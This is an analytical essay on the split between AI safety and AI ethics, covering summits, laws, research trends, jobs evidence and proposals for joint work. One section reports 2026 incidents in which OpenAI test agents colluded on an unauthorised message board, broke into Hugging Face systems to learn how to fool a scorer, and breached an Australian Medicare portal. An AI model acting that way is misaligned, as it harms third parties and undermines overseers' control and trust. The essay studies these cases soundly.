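Governments at the Seoul summit had planned to discuss their proposals for thresholds at the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The French hosts called it the AI Action Summit and gave much of it to investment, jobs, the environment and AI in the public interest. J. D. Vance, the US vice-president, told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. About 60 countries signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not.

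The Paris summit had mixed results for those who had criticised Bletchley. Work and inclusion were now on the agenda, and extinction received little attention. But the main message was that countries should adopt AI quickly, which did not address the concerns of people such as workers dismissed by an algorithm. India took a similar approach at the next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. It named the event the AI Impact Summit and made safe and trusted AI one of seven themes.

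Three days after the Paris summit ended, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It had launched the institute at Bletchley to test advanced models. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the renamed institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* described this as a significant departure from the institute's original mandate, which had covered risks from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control.

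The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had concentrated on security from the start. If they were right, the announcement mostly made an existing preference official. The institute kept its work on the catastrophic misuse of advanced models and gained a team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, such as the making of child abuse images, which was already happening. It dropped bias, although that was also a present problem. The announcement still shows that ministers were sorting risks by whether they involved an enemy or a criminal rather than by when they would occur, which left out harms such as biased lending programs.

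### State laws on frontier developers

American states moved the other way. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53, a narrower law on the same subject. It requires the largest developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. It also protects employee whistleblowers. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed a similar law that December, which takes effect in January 2027.

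Two large states thus created legal duties around catastrophic risk at a time when speakers at international summits had almost stopped mentioning it. One reason is that legislators had lowered their demands. SB 53 is mainly what Casper and colleagues call process regulation. Newsom had also asked for evidence when he vetoed the earlier bill, which made a law that produces evidence easier for him to sign.

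### Three explanations

People have offered three main explanations for these changes: AI became more capable, companies and donors paid for the attention, and new governments took office. The table compares each explanation with the dates.

| Change | Advancing capability | Money and lobbying | Political change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety's share of papers rises from 1.5% to 4.0%, 2023–2024 | Fits: researchers had capable chatbots to study | Possible, but nobody has traced the funding | No obvious connection |
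| Extinction statement, Bletchley and Seoul, 2023–2024 | Fits: all came after ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Possible: company leaders signed and took part | No obvious connection |
| Paris and the renamed institute, February 2025 | Does not fit: capability was still rising | Possible: governments wanted investment | Fits: new governments in Washington and London |
| Californian and New York laws, late 2025 | Fits | Fits poorly: large companies had fought SB 1047 | Fits in part: both governors opposed the president's party |

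The arrival of more capable models best explains the shift in research. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but papers take months to write and review, so 2024 was the first full year of conference papers about such systems. Safety's share of papers jumped that year. The topics that grew also support this explanation. Papers on attacking, defending and constraining models, which require a capable model to experiment on, rose from about six in 2020 to about 770 in 2025. Agent foundations, which is theoretical and doesn't require one, hardly grew. If fear of extinction alone had brought people into the field, theory should have gained researchers too, unless the newcomers preferred experiments.

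AI capability does not explain what governments did in 2025. The time horizon that METR measures kept growing, and by the New Delhi summit it was about twelve times as long as at the Paris summit. If officials had been following capability, they should have become steadily more worried. They seem to respond more to visible events, such as the release of ChatGPT or the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026, than to gradual gains in capability.

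Silva and Oduro attribute the rise of AI safety to "political and monetary influence". They reasonably suggest that company frameworks determine what gets tested for, and that the tests then shape which research gets funded and published. But they counted papers without tracing who funded them. Donors sympathetic to AI safety had also been active for years before 2023, so money explains the timing only if funding was much higher from that year on. Someone could check this by comparing the funders acknowledged in the 2,182 safety papers before and after ChatGPT's release.

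There is some direct evidence that companies withdrew money from AI ethics. In spring 2023, an opinion article in TRT World noted that Microsoft and Twitter had fired their ethics teams. The firings came before the extinction statement, so the statement cannot have caused them. Both companies were laying off thousands of people at the time, which suggests that managers considered ethics work dispensable, but doesn't suggest that they preferred safety work.

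Lobbying is harder to test because it can explain movement in either direction. Critics of Bletchley thought companies benefited when governments worried about extinction, since that made the companies indispensable advisers. After Paris, one could as easily say that companies benefited when governments stopped worrying. On the day it renamed the institute, the British government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore AI in public services. Researchers can't tell from the dates alone whether a company brought about a policy or adapted to it. They would need records of meetings and of changes to drafts.

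Political change best explains the turn of early 2025. Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January and revoked President Biden's executive order on AI the same day. Vance spoke in Paris three weeks later, and Kyle announced the institute's new name within days of the speech. Fortune (2025) likened Kyle's message to the American one about being less risk-averse. But Kyle's own party had come to power only the previous July and had made economic growth its priority, so he may not have needed prompting from the United States.

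The same politics worked against AI ethics, because Biden's order had dealt with present harms as well as future ones. Silva and Oduro describe a period when people attacked research merely associated with diversity. For anyone studying discrimination in 2025, a government that considered the subject illegitimate was probably a bigger obstacle than colleagues who worried about superintelligence.

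## When forecast harms became present ones

In 2026, two harms that people had long debated as forecasts seemed to arrive. AI agents broke into computer systems without authorisation, and economists found a growing employment gap among young people in the occupations most exposed to AI. These were now present concerns on three of Prunkl and Whittlestone's four dimensions, because the AI systems existed, the effects were immediate and researchers could examine the evidence. The fourth dimension, extremity, had not changed, since neither harm was close to a catastrophe.

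The events did not end the dispute. Breakthrough Journal describes a cycle in which frightening reports about agents appear and debunkers soon blame poor programming or lax security.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said the agents were its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skill, and they were searching Hugging Face's data for answers that would help them pass (Fortune, 2026).

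Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, then spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. They published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on 26 August. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. In the reasoning they wrote out as they worked, the agents most often said they were joining to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Greenblatt (2026) adds in his summary that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

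OpenAI did not pay for the investigation, but it agreed the scope with the investigators. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in or the company's plans to prevent another. The independent evidence therefore covers the agents' behaviour, and most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's precautions comes from the company itself. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

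### The Medicare portal

The second case happened earlier but became public later. In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It retrieved public and non-public data. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) suggests this could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records.

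The dates in the table come mostly from emails and text messages presented to the Australian parliament and set out in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach while reviewing old runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia | 83 |
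| 11 September | Agency staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm that the portal has a weakness | 88 |
| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office | 92 |
| 24 September | The government makes the breach public | 97 |

Neither the company nor the agency noticed the breach when it happened. This is some evidence against the roboticist Rodney Brooks's view that people will see AI's existential dangers coming in time to change course, although a small breach is much easier to miss than a threat to civilisation.

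The prime minister's department ran a rapid review with several agencies, including Services Australia itself. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 18 recommendations but did not publish the findings behind them. One recommendation was to consider requiring AI companies to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents within a set time. Another, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), was to consider a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm.

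On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also announced a new AI safety regulator that can impose financial penalties. He called the incident "minor in terms of direct implications" but said the next one might be more serious. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law. The government plans to introduce its bill in 2027. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that disclosing such breaches was voluntary at the time, and that OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a duty to report them.

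Casper and colleagues had recommended compulsory incident reports in February 2025. In Australia it took an incident to make the case for them.

### Loss of control or ordinary security failure

Some people saw the events as an early form of the loss of control that safety researchers had predicted. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wrote in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that the hack exposed a blind spot in AI policy. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the United Nations panel, took a similar view.

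The best support for this reading is a ten-year-old prediction. Amodei and colleagues predicted reward hacking, which they illustrated with a cleaning robot that disables its own vision. The agents at OpenAI earned credit for passing a test, and hundreds of them worked on fooling the scorer. The setting was very different, but the mechanism was the same. The prediction had evidence behind it, since researchers had already seen much simpler programs exploit mistakes in their objectives.

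Others saw an ordinary security failure. Haggstrom's *Going rogue* quotes Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity, as saying that if there was a failure, "it isn't that the AI wanted to hack something". Buckley blamed the people who designed the test and deliberately relaxed some normal controls. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

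According to a more detailed account in Breakthrough Journal, OpenAI had rewarded undetected cheating during training, so the agents learned to cheat and to hide it. The company then gave them impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power, turned off safeguards it uses in its commercial products, and kept the agents in a poorly secured environment. Agents trained and run this way could behave as these did without having a will of their own.

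Blaming the agents can also suit the company. Lawfare calls OpenAI's framing the most revealing part of the incident, because the company's first disclosure described neither negligence nor a badly configured test environment. Timnit Gebru has similarly complained that talk of "digital minds" shifts responsibility away from the people who build the software.

The two readings are more compatible than they sound, since poor containment and faulty training can both contribute to the same incident. Breakthrough Journal's explanation, that training rewarded cheating nobody had caught, describes reward hacking, and safety researchers' argument does not require the agent to have desires of its own. The remaining dispute is whether better containment would be enough.

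The agent in the Medicare case was also an internal one without the usual safeguards, which fits the security reading. But its task was to research public spending, so a test of hacking skill cannot be the whole explanation. According to The Decoder, METR has also documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, which makes one company's carelessness a less convincing explanation. However, Breakthrough Journal found no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercially released models with reasonable safeguards. The security reading will be much more plausible if the companies tighten their controls and the break-ins stop even as models improve.

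Breakthrough Journal also calls the idea of misalignment incoherent, because people apply it both to a model that follows instructions to make a bioweapon and to one that ignores instructions and hacks a website. This is a fair complaint about the word. The United Nations panel's definition of losing control avoids the problem because it covers the hacked website but not the bioweapon, which is misuse.

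METR wants companies to log such incidents and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. Investigators would ask what drove the behaviour and how training produced it. Six days of work at OpenAI partly answered the first question.

### Jobs for young workers

Forecasts of job loss predate current AI systems. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford estimated that 47% of American employment was in occupations at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Experts judged by hand whether 70 occupations could be automated, and a statistical model extended their judgements to 702. Three years later, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn put the figure at 9% in a study for the OECD. They looked at individual workers' tasks and found that many people in "automatable" occupations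 spent part of the day on work a machine could not do.

In May 2025, Dario Amodei, one of the researchers behind the cleaning robot example and now the head of Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to 10–20%.

The best-known evidence that AI has begun to affect employment comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford University, who use payroll records to track employment by age and occupation. In August 2026 they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The first version of their study, a year earlier, had put the relative decline at 13%. They also reported no widespread displacement of workers.

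A relative gap of 19% measures how far employment of young people in these jobs fell behind employment in the comparison group, not the share who were dismissed. If both groups started with 100 workers, the gap could arise because the exposed group fell to 81 while the comparison group stayed at 100, or because the exposed group stayed at 100 while the comparison group grew to about 123. Employers can also produce the gap by hiring fewer graduates, without dismissing anyone.

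In the first version, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen compared workers in more and less exposed jobs at the same company in the same period. This removes the effect of company-wide hiring cuts, such as those a company might make when it is losing customers. Older workers in the exposed occupations had not seen a similar decline. The fall was also concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them work, as one would expect if AI were the cause.

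Other economists have looked for effects and found almost none. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they found no significant effect on earnings or hours, and they could rule out an average effect of more than a percent or two. In October 2025, researchers at the Yale Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution found that the mix of occupations in the United States was not changing much faster than it had when computers and the internet spread, and that part of the shift had begun before ChatGPT appeared.

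These results do not directly contradict the Stanford ones. People aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs are a small part of any workforce, so a large fall among them might not show up in an average. The two negative studies are also older, and Denmark may differ from the United States.

Employment may instead have fallen for reasons unrelated to AI. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and the US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Comparing workers within one company does not fully remove these effects, because a software firm short of cash may stop hiring junior programmers but keep hiring receptionists. The Federal Reserve began cutting rates in September 2024, but the gap was wider in 2026 than in 2025. This is some evidence against the interest-rate explanation, though hiring can take years to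 recover.

So far, the early forecasts look more accurate in direction than in detail. Frey and Osborne gave application developers only about a 4% chance of automation, yet young software developers are among the workers whose employment fell most in the Stanford data. Amodei was apparently right to worry about entry-level office work in particular. The evidence doesn't show anything close to the loss of half of such jobs or 10% unemployment, though his five-year window runs until 2030.

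The employment evidence also plays a different role in the dispute from the break-ins, because the present-focused side was already concerned about workers' prospects. Trippenbach and colleagues found that warnings about jobs were far more persuasive than warnings about extinction. Researchers can now study the early effects in payroll records, but deciding whether a 22-year-old should train for something else still requires a forecast.

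### The argument of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, endorsed the warning. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". When the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Geoffrey Hinton about this figure the next day, he called it "not unreasonable".

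Four days after Coxon's announcement, Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among the companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Many of the answers repeated the argument that future risks distract from present ones. Prospect quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, as writing that if regulation is built around "a future fantasy", we "lose sight of where the real power lies". Salon quotes Gebru, who listed autonomous weapons, climate damage and employers who use AI as an excuse to fire people, and said the "machine-god narrative" was "meant to distract us" from these.

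People with little else in common also revived the charge about motive. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. The radical writer Richard Seymour said that inflating the threat was a form of corporate hype. But Coxon had just resigned, and Hubinger was publicly saying that his employer was not clearly on track to solve the problem, neither of which seems likely to help sell Claude.

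Prospect's more original complaint is about expertise. Its writer was dismayed that journalists hardly asked how Coxon and Hubinger had arrived at their claims and assumed that the people who make a technology must know best. Emily Bender made a related point about how the news coverage was constructing expertise, either ignoring critics or confining them to a "sceptics box". This is the claim about standing again, but it is now easier to check, because someone could count who appeared on news programmes that September and in what role.

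The objection also has some substance apart from standing. Researchers who train a model learn first-hand how it misbehaves in tests. They learn much less about how governments, armies and power companies would respond to a hostile system, and Hubinger's estimate depends on both.

The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* applied the distraction argument to military AI, which earlier critics had mostly treated as a side issue. It argues that fear of runaway AI helps people avoid thinking about AI that obeys orders. Its main example is Lavender, a program the Israeli military used to list people to kill in Gaza, according to the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham. The military has denied using AI to identify militants in this way. If Abraham is right, the harm is far worse than a refused loan, and better methods for keeping AI under human control would not have prevented it.

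The Nation still concedes that the researchers' fears cannot be dismissed. It calls AI the most dangerous technology since nuclear weapons and says governments should nationalise AI companies, which is a stricter policy than anything in Amodei's essay. Someone can therefore accept the distraction argument and still want much stronger action on future risk.

Breakthrough Journal's writers, who support technological progress, complain that fear of extinction diverts attention from catastrophes that people could cause with AI, such as a nuclear exchange that kills hundreds of millions. In 2016, the neglected harm that concerned Kate Crawford was discrimination by programs already in use, whereas ten years later these writers are pointing to a harm that most people in AI ethics would have called speculative.

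### Sincere but wrong

Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the debate had narrowed to whether the people warning of extinction were right or dishonest. They proposed a third possibility, that the warnings are sincere but mistaken, and bad for AI safety. This is a better answer to the warnings than the charge of dishonesty because people can assess it without knowing executives' motives.

Narayanan and Kapoor also agreed with more of the other side's case than most critics do. They argued that societies spend too little on rare disasters and that AI makes several of these more likely. Their main example was the pandemic. International experts warned of one in 2019 and estimated that adequate preparation would cost one or two dollars per person per year in most countries, but governments did not pay. Narayanan and Kapoor thought cybersecurity was even worse off, because insurers and markets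 do not properly price the risk of a very large failure. They considered Amodei's warning that swarms of agents might take over the internet somewhat exaggerated but worth studying.

Their evidence that extinction warnings do harm is that the agents' break-ins produced a few headlines, while one junior researcher's resignation dominated the news. They explain this by distinguishing concern about a subject from its salience, which is how highly people rank it among everything else they care about. The data scientist David Shor found that 64% of American voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Yet in Gallup's polls, only about half a percent of respondents name AI or technology as the country's most important problem. A prediction that everyone will die can briefly overcome this indifference in a way that a break-in at a little-known company cannot.

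This is good evidence that the two subjects received unequal attention, but weaker evidence that one distracted from the other. Hugging Face disclosed the attack in July and the investigators reported in August, both before Coxon resigned, so his warning cannot be why they failed to make headlines. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves explain that hacks are in the news every day and that this one hurt no ordinary person, which would have been true without any talk of extinction.

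Australia's example also counts against the claim that such warnings lead to worse policy. Two months after Coxon's announcement, when extinction was getting unusual attention, Albanese's government responded to a minor, well-documented breach by proposing a regulator and reporting duties. Other governments may have behaved differently, and one example cannot show what Australia would have done if extinction had received less attention that autumn.

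### What an incident can confirm

In the Hugging Face attack, agents broke into another company's computers in pursuit of a good score, and hundreds of them cooperated without instructions. Before it, someone could reasonably have doubted that agents would do either. The earlier illustration of a power cut required five steps, each with an 80% chance. The first two were that agents became able to carry out a long hacking operation and that someone ran them without effective safeguards. If we take those two as given, the chance that the other three all happen is 0.8³, or about 51%, compared with 33% for all five. The attack is therefore relevant to planning for a blackout, even though the grid's own defences remain untested.

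It is much weaker evidence for Hubinger's figure. Suppose, again for illustration, that an incident like this had a 90% chance of happening by now if AI is on course to kill everyone, and a 60% chance if it is not, because careless testing would often produce one anyway. By Bayes' rule, the incident multiplies the odds of extinction by 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5. Someone who started at 10% should move to about 14%, and someone who started at 1% should move to about 1.5%, so they would still disagree almost as much as before.

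This calculation depends on the choice between the two readings. The more an incident looks like the ordinary result of lax security, the closer the two chances are and the less anyone should change their mind about extinction. Repeated incidents would not each multiply the odds by 1.5, since ten break-ins with the same cause provide little more evidence than one. A break-in by a released model with its safeguards working would be much stronger evidence, because people who blame lax security do not expect it.

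## Proposals for joining the two kinds of work

If incidents like the Hugging Face attack barely narrow the gap between people's estimates of extinction risk, the AI safety and AI ethics communities will need to cooperate before they agree on how large the risks are. Several researchers have proposed ways to do this. How much would have to change depends on how separate the two communities are now, which two studies have tried to measure.

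### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences and kept those that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. In a trial, this filter let through too many irrelevant papers, so they had a language model check the papers it kept, which left 6,442. A paper's score is the share of its keyword matches that come from the safety list, so a paper with three safety matches and one ethics match scores 0.75. An author's score combines the scores of their papers.

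Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people on the same side. The figure would be about 50% if the two sides were equally large and researchers chose colleagues regardless of field.

The separation is probably less sharp than the figure suggests. Just over half of these authors had matches on both lists. Roytburg and Miller's percentages fit together exactly if every author belongs to one side or the other, so they apparently assigned each mixed author to the side that author leaned towards. A paper by someone who scores 0.55 and someone who scores 0.45 would then count as a link between two communities, although the two people have nearly the same interests. The keywords are also broad. The safety list includes "testing" and "validation", which could appear in almost any paper on biased software. The phrase "two overlapping communities",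 from Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, fits the mixed authors better than Roytburg and Miller's "schism".

The study's other well-known result needs more caution. According to its abstract, just 5% of papers provide more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but the detailed results are about authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors, roughly 230 people, lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the best-connected 5% still lay on 86.4% of the chains. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from a few prolific people who connect everyone, whatever their field.

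Ethics researchers are also rather loosely connected to one another. A chain of co-authors links 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers within five steps, compared with 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each field and 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers. If the field labels were assigned at random, 21.5% of the cross-field pairs would be linked, so the two fields are modestly separated.

### What the papers discuss

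Researchers can also engage with each other's work without writing together. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined this kind of engagement in 3,555 papers. About half came from the two main AI ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT. The rest were AI safety papers, including unreviewed ones from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

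A language model gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. One was for engagement, meaning how far the paper discusses the other field's positions. The other was for integration, meaning how far it combines the concerns of both fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treated 1 and 2 as low and 3 and 4 as high, which gives four modes:

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 95.4% of the total |
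| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational (1.48% against 0.34%), and safety papers were somewhat more likely to build bridges (2.14% against 1.19%).

The 95.4% figure is easy to misread because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, but their scores can show only that discussion is missing, not why. Someone who writes about a new way to attack image classifiers has little reason to discuss racial justice. More than a quarter of the papers mention the other field in passing and still count as disengaged. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also don't compare these fields with other neighbouring fields, whose researchers might ignore each other's work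 just as much.

The classification is uncertain too. The researchers checked 272 papers by hand, and their first judgements agreed only moderately with the model's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration). Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they found those reasons convincing, so the higher figures are not an independent test. Their sample also included only 100 of the papers classed as disengaged. Even if the model classified all 100 correctly, it could plausibly have misclassified up to 3% of the rest, or about 100 papers. That could increase the 163 papers in the other three modes by more than half.

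Neither study can show that the separation does harm, but they suggest where the fields could work together. About three in ten of the 59 bridging papers deal with moral reasoning, such as whose values a model should follow, compared with one in ten of the disengaged papers. No bridging paper deals with robustness against attack, the subject of a fifth of the disengaged papers.

### Actions that both sides favour

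Baum made one of the earliest proposals in his paper on presentists and futurists. He identified three activities that each side would support for its own reasons. The first is making it normal for AI researchers to care about the effects of their work on society. The second is technical research that is useful for both current and future AI, such as Amodei, Olah and colleagues' work on avoiding accidents, which people on both sides had praised. The third is policy, since officials who learn to deal with today's AI will be better prepared for later systems.

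Each proposal depends on something that may not happen. A norm that starts with biased software has to last until much more capable systems arrive. Baum thought it could, because norms against slavery and racism have lasted. Governments have to hire people who understand AI, although companies pay them far more, and a law has to be general enough to still apply when the technology changes. Baum's example of such wording, "choose the AI design that is more beneficial to society", would certainly still apply, but an inspector could not enforce it, and the two sides disagree about what is more beneficial.

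Baum also wanted to replace the division between the factions with one between people who develop AI for the good of society and people who develop it for intellectual satisfaction. This made some sense in 2018, when he could complain that many researchers regarded social effects as somebody else's job. It is less useful now that the largest AI companies all claim to be working for humanity's benefit, a claim that Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres would see as part of the problem.

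*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, a 2019 article by Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, asks for less. It calls seeing the two sets of issues as disconnected a mistake, and proposes that each side use what the other already produces, such as policy research or forecasts. Researchers could do this without a joint programme, but they would have to read outside their own field, which few of them seem to do.

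### Agreement without shared reasons

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) borrows the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law. In such an agreement, people who disagree about principles agree on a particular measure without resolving that disagreement. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a standard example, since countries with very different philosophies could accept the same list of rights.

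In their account, such an agreement is suitable when two conditions hold: nobody is likely to settle the underlying disagreement soon, and some practical problem is urgent. They suggested four subjects on which the AI communities might manage it:

- Publication of risky research. One side worries about criminals and disinformation, the other about the eventual release of very advanced systems.
- Military AI, where campaigners from both sides had already worked together for years.
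- Disinformation, which harms people now and also weakens a society's ability to respond to later dangers.
- Technology that secretly steers people's behaviour. One side objects to companies and governments that do this today. The other fears that some future generation could use it to fix its own values permanently.

Stix and Maas believed that researchers influence policy more when they are united. In the 1970s, biologists met at Asilomar in California to agree on standards for altering DNA, and scientists who opposed missile defences helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting them. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarrelled publicly in 2003 and missed a chance to influence how their field developed. These are only three cases, and it is hard to tell whether unity caused the successes. The missile scientists also united around one concrete goal, whereas the two AI communities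 would first have to find one.

They acknowledge drawbacks. An agreement of this kind can break down without warning when AI changes, because nobody has worked out how far it extends. It can also end a conversation that would have led to a better policy. Worst of all, the parties may agree only on something vague, such as that developers should be responsible. They would then have given up the chance to argue about principles and still have no usable rule.

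### Risk and the politics of risk

Sætra and Danaher think the two sides are often answering different questions. The first is how likely a given harm is and how bad it would be, and the second is who gains when people talk about it. A safety researcher who says that runaway AI could kill everyone is usually answering the first question. A critic who replies that this claim suits Silicon Valley is answering the second, so both may be right.

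For the first question, Sætra and Danaher recommend the methods companies use to manage risk. Staff place each hazard on a grid according to its likelihood and impact, then respond in proportion. A chemical firm can plan for a spill next month and for the eventual end of its whole business model without treating either as a distraction from the other. On their rough grid for AI, extinction has a low likelihood and a very high impact, while discrimination is extremely likely but has a smaller impact.

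The separation is useful because it lets critics of existential risk argue specifically that others have put it in the wrong place on the grid. But someone still has to decide where it goes, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objections to estimates of extinction apply to that decision too. Sætra and Danaher also concede that some people believe the choice of what goes on the grid is political, and if it is, the grid cannot be neutral. *AI Risks* similarly treats the choice of words as part of the dispute, since one camp describes AI's dangers as matters of safety and another as matters of ethics or integrity. A critic who agrees to talk in terms of "risk" may feel they have already conceded part of the argument.

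### Shared problems

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh advocate critical bridging, in which people identify what they cannot agree on and cooperate on the rest. They limit this to research problems and do not try to unite the communities or their philosophies. Coexistence would be easier and lets an organisation appear united, but at a typical conference it means separate sessions on fairness and on alignment whose audiences never meet. Problems that involve both fairness and alignment can then go unstudied.

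They found several openings for joint work. Both fields doubt that current tests measure what they are meant to, but they seldom examine the question together. Protective measures can also interfere with each other. A paper they cite proves that training a model to be both private and resistant to attack is harder than training it to be either one alone. Someone has to study such conflicts and find out whom they hurt.

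Roytburg and Miller suggest a benchmark that a model can pass only if it resists attempts to bypass its safeguards and also treats different groups fairly. They also want conferences to require each paper to have co-authors and reviewers from both technical and social fields. That would give young researchers a career reason to work across fields, but it could also lead teams to add a co-author only to satisfy the rule.

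### One policy: independent audits

Independent audits are a good test of these proposals because both communities want them. The auditors are outsiders with no stake in the result who examine an AI system and report on it. Sætra and Danaher name audits as one area where the two sides might reach a truce. A hypothetical law could require an audit of any AI agent that companies use to recruit staff. In this example, the agent runs on a general-purpose model, reads applications, and can access the employer's email and files.

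The law would give both groups access they could hardly get alone. AI ethics researchers have often had to test products from the outside, as Buolamwini and Gebru did with photographs of members of parliament, but the law would let them see the employer's records. Safety researchers, who depend heavily on companies' permission, as METR did at Anthropic and OpenAI, would get a legal right of entry. Both groups need the same protections, including a rule that companies cannot dismiss auditors for an unwelcome finding.

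They part over what to audit.

| Question | An auditor from AI ethics | An auditor from AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| What is the subject? | The agent as this employer uses it | The underlying model, whoever uses it |
| When? | After it has processed real applications | Before release, and again after major changes |
| What is the test? | Send in matched applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race or sex | Tempt the agent to open files it has no permission to read, or to hide its mistakes |
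| What does the auditor need? | Hiring records and interviews with rejected applicants | The model with its safeguards switched off, and logs of its reasoning |
| What counts as failure? | One group is wrongly rejected more often | The agent breaks its limits even once in a serious way |
| Who should read the report? | The public, including the applicants | Mainly the regulator, if the details would help an attacker |

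Under Baum's approach, the law is worth supporting because it would train inspectors who could later examine more capable systems. Under Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's proposal, safety researchers would forecast which abilities the inspectors should prepare for, and ethics researchers would contribute their experience of auditing products in use. Sætra and Danaher's grid would help decide which employers and models to inspect first.

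Stix and Maas's warning about vagueness matters most here. A law that demands "independent audits" would satisfy everyone until an auditor had to choose between the two columns of the table. By their advice, the law should list the tests, but writing the list brings back the disagreement that the agreement was supposed to avoid. The obvious compromise is to include both sets of tests, which would cost more. An auditor who ran both could notice when a fix for one fault made the other worse, which an auditor who ran only one set could not.

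The two sides have so far shown little sign of working on this together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 13 of the 38 bridging papers from AI safety discussed public oversight, which includes audits and incident reports, compared with only 1 of the 21 from AI ethics. Of the 26 ethics papers that confronted AI safety, 7 discussed oversight. The numbers are small, but they suggest that ethics researchers in this collection raised oversight more often when arguing with AI safety than when cooperating with it.

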